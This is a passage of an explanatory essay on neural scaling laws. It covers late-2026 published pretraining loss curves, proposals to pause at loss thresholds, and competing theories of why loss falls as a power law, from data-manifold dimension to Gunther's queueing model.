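A compute saving that is the same at every scale lowers the scaling law's constant but doesn't change its exponent. Some improvements work better in larger models, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. Suppose it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows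 steadily in between, the exponent rises from 0.050 to about 0.056, which makes the line slightly steeper. A test on small models would miss nearly all of the benefit.

### The loss curves of late 2026

For years the leading companies kept their models' losses private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of them. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that companies should use loss to compare models and agree on shared safety standards. The figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

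*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are far below DeepMind's floor of 1.69, but they don't contradict it, because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than web text and so has a different floor.

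Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The chart can't show whether this drop breaks the trend, because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart and wished for the same plot with training compute on that axis, which is what a comparison with Welch's graph needs. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is about 16 per cent. On a line with OpenAI's 2020 exponent, which may not suit this code, that would take about 37 times as much compute. OpenAI could have got the same result by using 37 times the compute with its old recipe, by making the recipe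 37 times as efficient, or by increasing both compute and efficiency about sixfold. The chart is also consistent with a steeper line.

One sceptical reading requires no new scaling law. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, the company applied two years of accumulated research at once around March 2026, then quickly made use of computing power it already had. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. It fits with Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

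The same post raises problems with the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. The post's author doubted this but thought it possible because the sample of code is small.

Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with a loss curve from Anthropic, where the first author of the 2020 study is now chief science officer. Like OpenAI's curve, it shows loss falling over time. The two curves are good evidence that pretraining is still producing gains, but they plot loss against time, so they can't show whether the exponent has changed.

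### Why a limit on loss is not a limit on ability

Even if no recipe could ever get below the line, AI models could still become much more capable, partly because a small change in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) compared this with economic growth, which is smooth in total but does not show the particular technologies behind it.

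Emergent abilities are the clearest case. Tay and colleagues describe some hard tasks on which PaLM scored no better than chance with 62 billion parameters but clearly better with 540 billion. U-PaLM could do some such tasks with 62 billion or even 8 billion, so size alone doesn't determine the threshold.

Sceptics argue that many such jumps come from the scoring. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time succeeds on 0.1 per cent of attempts. At 70 per cent per token it succeeds on 3 per cent, and at 90 per cent on 35 per cent. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score seems to jump suddenly. This weakens the idea that something sudden happens inside the model, but a user who needs the whole answer still sees a useless model become useful.

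Models can also improve without any change in their pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as o3 also use extra compute on each answer to write out intermediate steps, but Welch's horizontal axis includes only training compute.

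The difference now matters in practice. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on levels of loss and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries, among other things, that companies held at a given loss would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

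The opposite mismatch seems to have occurred in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's losses broke their trend while two broad capability indices did not. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use a longer answer.

Lower loss is still a good sign of a more capable model, especially among models trained in similar ways, although a model's loss doesn't limit what further training can add. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found a nearly linear relation between language models' average benchmark scores and how well the models compressed text, which is another way of expressing loss.

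### How viewers retold the claim

The frontier slopes downwards, so a model that moves along it keeps improving. The video's title is easy to misread as a statement that AI has stopped improving. One blog's summary of the video, *[Market Trends] AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* (2024), describes the frontier as a performance limit beyond which error rates cannot decrease, and adds that the rates "eventually plateau" as models grow. It later contradicts this opening by saying that larger models bring consistent gains. The video discusses levelling off in a separate part, on the entropy of text.

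There is little documented criticism of the title. In a physics talk, Gunther disputes that the frontier is a new law of nature, but the talk responds to the video's larger question rather than its wording. The best correction is Welch's own list of references, which few viewers are likely to open.

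## Whether the shape of the data explains the line

The theory in the video dates from April 2020, three months after OpenAI's study. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argued that the dimension of the data manifold sets the scaling exponent. They called the theory conjectural, and it makes testable predictions.

### Measuring the dimension of the data

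Under the manifold hypothesis, the video's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, lie on a surface with far fewer than 784 dimensions. Yuxi Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions* (2023) gives the simpler example of a flat square rolled up like a Swiss roll. Each point has three coordinates in space, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the square.

The relevant dimension depends on the task. A network that only names digits can ignore their slant, so Sharma and Kaplan measured dimension from a trained network's internal signals rather than raw pixels. Their method compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, which is half of them when d = 1 and about one in a thousand when d = 10. In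 tests on artificial data, the method worked well up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated the dimension beyond that.

### From dimension to exponent

Suppose a network learns a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube by using its N parameters to divide the cube into about N pieces and fit a flat patch to the function on each piece.

1. If N equal pieces fill the cube, each has a width of about N^(−1/d).
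2. A smooth curve departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to the width squared, so the error in each piece is about N^(−2/d).
3. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

The last step also works for cross-entropy, once the irreducible loss is subtracted, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss in proportion to their square. The flat patches appear in networks built from ReLUs, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, because these networks produce functions made of flat pieces.

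In two dimensions, using four times as many pieces halves the width of each piece and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. In d dimensions, the same reduction in loss takes 2^d times as many pieces.

| Dimension of the surface | Exponent 4/d | Cut in avoidable loss from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 37% |
| 53 | 0.075 | 16% |
| 784 | 0.005 | 1% |

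The manifold matters because, as the last row shows, a larger network would hardly help if digit images filled all 784 dimensions. The theory also offers a reason why the line is so long. In 53 dimensions, halving the width of the pieces takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ times as many parameters, so a network can grow enormously before its resolution changes much.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, successful training and a smooth function with no special structure that makes it easier to learn. Such structure can make the loss fall faster, so 4/d is an approximate lower bound on α. Sharma and Kaplan demonstrated this by adding two artificial tasks, one with three inputs and one with six. The dimension of the combined surface was roughly the sum of the two tasks' dimensions, but the network could learn the tasks separately, and the larger dimension set the exponent.

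### Data, model size and compute

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) makes a matching argument for data. With D random examples on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example is about D^(−1/d). If the network reproduces every example exactly, and both the network and the true function are smooth, its error can't grow much over that distance. These assumptions guarantee only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d). To reach D^(−4/d), the network must also approximate the true function between examples as well as flat patches would. Language models don't reproduce all their training text exactly, so the argument fits them only loosely.

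Bahri and colleagues call this kind of scaling resolution-limited. It applies when either data or model size is the bottleneck and the other is effectively unlimited. They also describe variance-limited scaling, in which the bottleneck stays fixed while the other quantity grows. For example, as a small network is trained on more data, its loss approaches the lowest it can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D because random variation between training sets shrinks at that rate. Similarly, as a network trained on a fixed dataset gets wider, its loss approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks as 1/width. Both exponents are 1 regardless of the data, and experiments with small networks closely matched this prediction.

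That makes four cases, two for data and two for model size. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), a theoretical paper on simpler models, later corrected this division. It argues that the two kinds of scaling are not separate regimes, because a bottleneck quantity and a non-bottleneck quantity are always present together. Language models' exponents are far below 1, so the resolution-limited argument is the one that could explain them.

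The line in Welch's graph shows how loss changes with compute, a relationship that Sharma and Kaplan left for future work. Under DeepMind's formula, if the exponents for parameters and data are both 4/d, the exponent of the compute frontier is 2/d, again after subtracting the irreducible loss.

### Tests on artificial data and images

The cleanest tests use a "teacher", a network with random settings, to generate data for "student" networks, so researchers can choose the number of inputs and produce as many examples as they like. Sharma and Kaplan used teachers with 2 to 19 inputs and measured the dimension inside the trained students. Across this range, 4/α was close to the measured dimension. When they changed the power to which the loss raises each error, the exponent changed as the theory predicts.

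For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, 4/α also matched the measured dimension quite well. The trends were less clear on MNIST and two other image sets. Bahri and colleagues varied the amount of data instead and found that the relationship was "less clear" for standard image sets than for teacher–student data. But adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, while merging the classes into broader categories didn't, which suggests the images matter more than the labels.

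Yuxi Liu repeated both kinds of experiment. Liu tried to match the original teacher–student design but got messier results than the published ones. On CIFAR-10, 20 networks of about 5,000 to 115,000 parameters gave a slope close to the prediction for a 17-dimensional surface. The theory therefore has support from image data, though from very small networks.

### What happens with language

OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies a dimension of 4/0.076 ≈ 53, and its exponent of 0.095 for tokens implies 42. To check the figure of 53, Sharma and Kaplan fed 10,000 texts to a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and recorded its internal signals at the last token of each. They measured a dimension of more than 90. This satisfies the inequality, since 4/90 is about 0.044, which is less than 0.076, but they acknowledged that a match would have been more exciting.

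Signals from the first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, which would have fitted well. Sharma and Kaplan did not use this figure because such an early layer may not reflect what the model uses to predict the next token. When they took all their points from a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7, so the measurement depends heavily on which points one compares.

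A larger problem with the comparison is that the theory describes the loss above the floor, while OpenAI fitted a power law to the total loss. Under DeepMind's corrected formula with unlimited data, the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.348. But when the total loss is 2.3, of which 1.82 is the floor, the total falls with an exponent of only about 0.07. Fitting the total loss can therefore make the implied dimension several times too large.

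DeepMind's exponents, which exclude the floor, imply a much smaller dimension. The last column of the table uses a different version of the theory, from *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024). This version assumes a less smooth function and predicts exponents of 2/d for parameters and 2/(2 + d) for data.

| Fit | Exponent | Dimension from 4/d | Dimension from Havrilla and Liao's formulas |
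|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, parameters | 0.076 | 53 | 26 |
| OpenAI, tokens | 0.095 | 42 | 19 |
| DeepMind, parameters | 0.34 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepMind, tokens | 0.28 | 14 | 5 |
| Corrected DeepMind, parameters | 0.348 | 11 | 6 |
| Corrected DeepMind, tokens | 0.366 | 11 | 3 |

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also treats DeepMind's exponent as more reliable than OpenAI's for inferring the data's geometry, though it attributes OpenAI's lower value to training large models on too little data.

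The corrected exponents for parameters and tokens imply the same dimension under the 4/d rule, 11, as they should if one surface governs both. But 11 is much further from the measured 90 than the original estimate of 53 was. The inequality still holds, since the corrected exponents are about eight times the minimum of 0.044. A prediction this loose is hard to refute and gives little reason to believe that the manifold sets the exponent for language.

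Newer measurements of dimension are lower. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, including a GPT-2 that seems to be the one Sharma and Kaplan used. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values from 5 to 38, regardless of the models' size. These are closer to 11, but estimates for language models range from 5 to over 90, so a researcher could match almost any exponent by choosing the layer and sampling method.

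Havrilla and Liao ran the best direct test for language. They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, simple stories and computer code, and used the measured dimension of each dataset to predict its data exponent. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured exponents, which is good agreement, although an error of 0.02 would be about a fifth of an exponent as small as OpenAI's. Their predictions of the exponent for model size, which they checked against existing model families, were less accurate.

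They also had to assume how smooth the function is. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) instead estimated smoothness from the scaling curves, and the curves for model size and for data gave different values. If researchers can adjust smoothness for each experiment, agreement with the measured dimension is weaker evidence.

### Learning one skill at a time

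*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the power law without assuming a smooth surface. It supposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. If the k-th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and a model learns the most common ones first, the loss remaining after it has learned n of them is proportional to n^(−α).

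If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^(−α). The model also needs a minimum number of examples of each skill, so the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that this can work. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 add up to an odd or an even number. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Unlike the manifold theory, their model therefore connects the smooth line to sudden new abilities.

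The evidence from real language models is thinner. In Pythia, a family of public models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 over the first six sizes, but the seventh didn't fit the trend. To look for quanta, the team grouped 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the smallest model would change to predict each one better. Some groups made sense, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of −1.24, against an expected −1.08, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. DeepMind's exponent of 0.34 would give a slope of −1.34, which is also within that range, so the test can't be used to determine which exponent is right.

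The predicted relation between the two exponents fits the measurements no better. It gives a data exponent of 0.071 from OpenAI's parameter exponent of 0.076, but OpenAI measured 0.095. It gives 0.26 from the corrected DeepMind parameter exponent of 0.348, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. Michaud and colleagues themselves noted that most tokens improve gradually with model size, so a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many overlapping skills.

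The two accounts may be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model of data in which separate skills and a single dominant manifold are limiting cases.

### Exponents from the network itself

Since 2025, Yizhou Liu of MIT and colleagues have argued that the exponents come mainly from the design of language models. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, combines three results:

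- A model represents many more features than the width of its internal signals allows, so the features overlap and interfere. This part of the loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width.
- Successive layers do similar work and reduce errors by averaging, which leaves a part proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.
- The function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, together with the cross-entropy loss, makes learning slow down as predictions sharpen. This part falls as the cube root of training time.

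A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow at the same rate, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3). In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to D, which gives a second loss term that falls as D^(−1/3). The compute frontier then has an exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, close to the 0.178 from DeepMind's corrected formula.

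Liu tested this on about 200 of DeepMind's runs, using the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width result is impressive, but the depth result is less so because the theory also allowed an exponent of 3, and Liu used the data to choose between the two. The data exponent is about three standard errors below one third, which Liu attributes to differences in learning rate between runs. In Pythia models, where Liu's team used training time directly, the exponents were close to one third.

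The main disagreement with the manifold theory is about what would happen if the data changed. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the power law from overlapping features persists across a wide range of data structures. Liu therefore thinks a new architecture could make the line steeper, and gives 1/2 as the most optimistic exponent for compute. On this view, the line is a property of the networks people build today, one of the possibilities Welch raised.

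### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, also start from the data, but they measure how words depend on earlier words instead of the dimension of a surface. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√D, so a model can detect links only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)).

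More context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Together, the two relationships imply that the loss should fall as D^(−γ/(2β)). For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The losses of transformers trained on increasing amounts of each dataset closely followed the predicted slopes.

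This is stronger evidence than fitting a theory to a known exponent, because the formula has no adjustable constants and gives different exponents for different texts. It still depends partly on the training runs, since the team estimated γ from trained models, though the values were similar across several kinds of model. The models also used at most a few tens of tokens of context. The team fitted the loss without subtracting a floor, so 0.185 and 0.141 aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's exponents.

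Both this result and Liu's seemingly contradictory claim that exponents don't depend on the details of the data could be right, because the two theories describe different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by the amount of data, whereas Liu's exponent comes from models trained on fresh text and limited by training time. Cagnetta and colleagues also note that other researchers have found power laws in networks trained on random walks, where the data have no explicit power-law structure.

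### Gunther's answer from queueing theory

Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, gave his talk at an American Physical Society meeting in March 2025. His slides cite the video as the source of the words "We don't know why". In the talk's abstract, *Does the Efficiency Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?*, he answers the video's question "in the negative".

Gunther models training as a queue of unprocessed tokens. In a computer that slows down as jobs pile up, the queue can settle at either a short length or a long, congested one. He draws these states as two valleys separated by a hump. The path from the shallow valley over the hump to the deep one is S-shaped, like the loss curve of a model in training. He then repeats the calculation for larger systems, rescaling each by a factor of ten, and draws a line with an exponent of 0.05 through the lowest points. The same mathematics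 describes congestion on the internet, so he concludes that the frontier isn't new physics.

Matching 0.05 is weak evidence for this model. OpenAI had published the number five years earlier, and Gunther doesn't derive it from any measured property of text or networks. The exponent also depends on how one fits the curve, and is about 0.18 in DeepMind's corrected formula with the floor removed. A convincing queueing model would have to predict something new, such as how the exponent changes with the training text. Gunther's model doesn't establish that the line isn't a new law of nature, though he may be right about that.

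### Whether "we don't know why" is fair

It was fair in September 2024. Five months before the video, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad research review, said that the causes of scaling laws "remain poorly understood" and listed at least three competing explanations of the resolution-limited kind. Two months after the video, Havrilla and Liao wrote that there was still no rigorous understanding for transformers. In July 2025, *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) said it was still unclear how the theories applied to language models.

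As of late 2026, the phrase is too pessimistic. Researchers know several mechanisms that produce power laws, and at least two theories give exponents close to those of real language models. They don't know which mechanism sets the slope for the largest models. One useful experiment would be to train the same network on texts with very different statistics, using each text only once, and subtract the floor from every loss. The results would support Liu's account if the exponents stayed near one third, or an explanation based on the data if they changed with the text.
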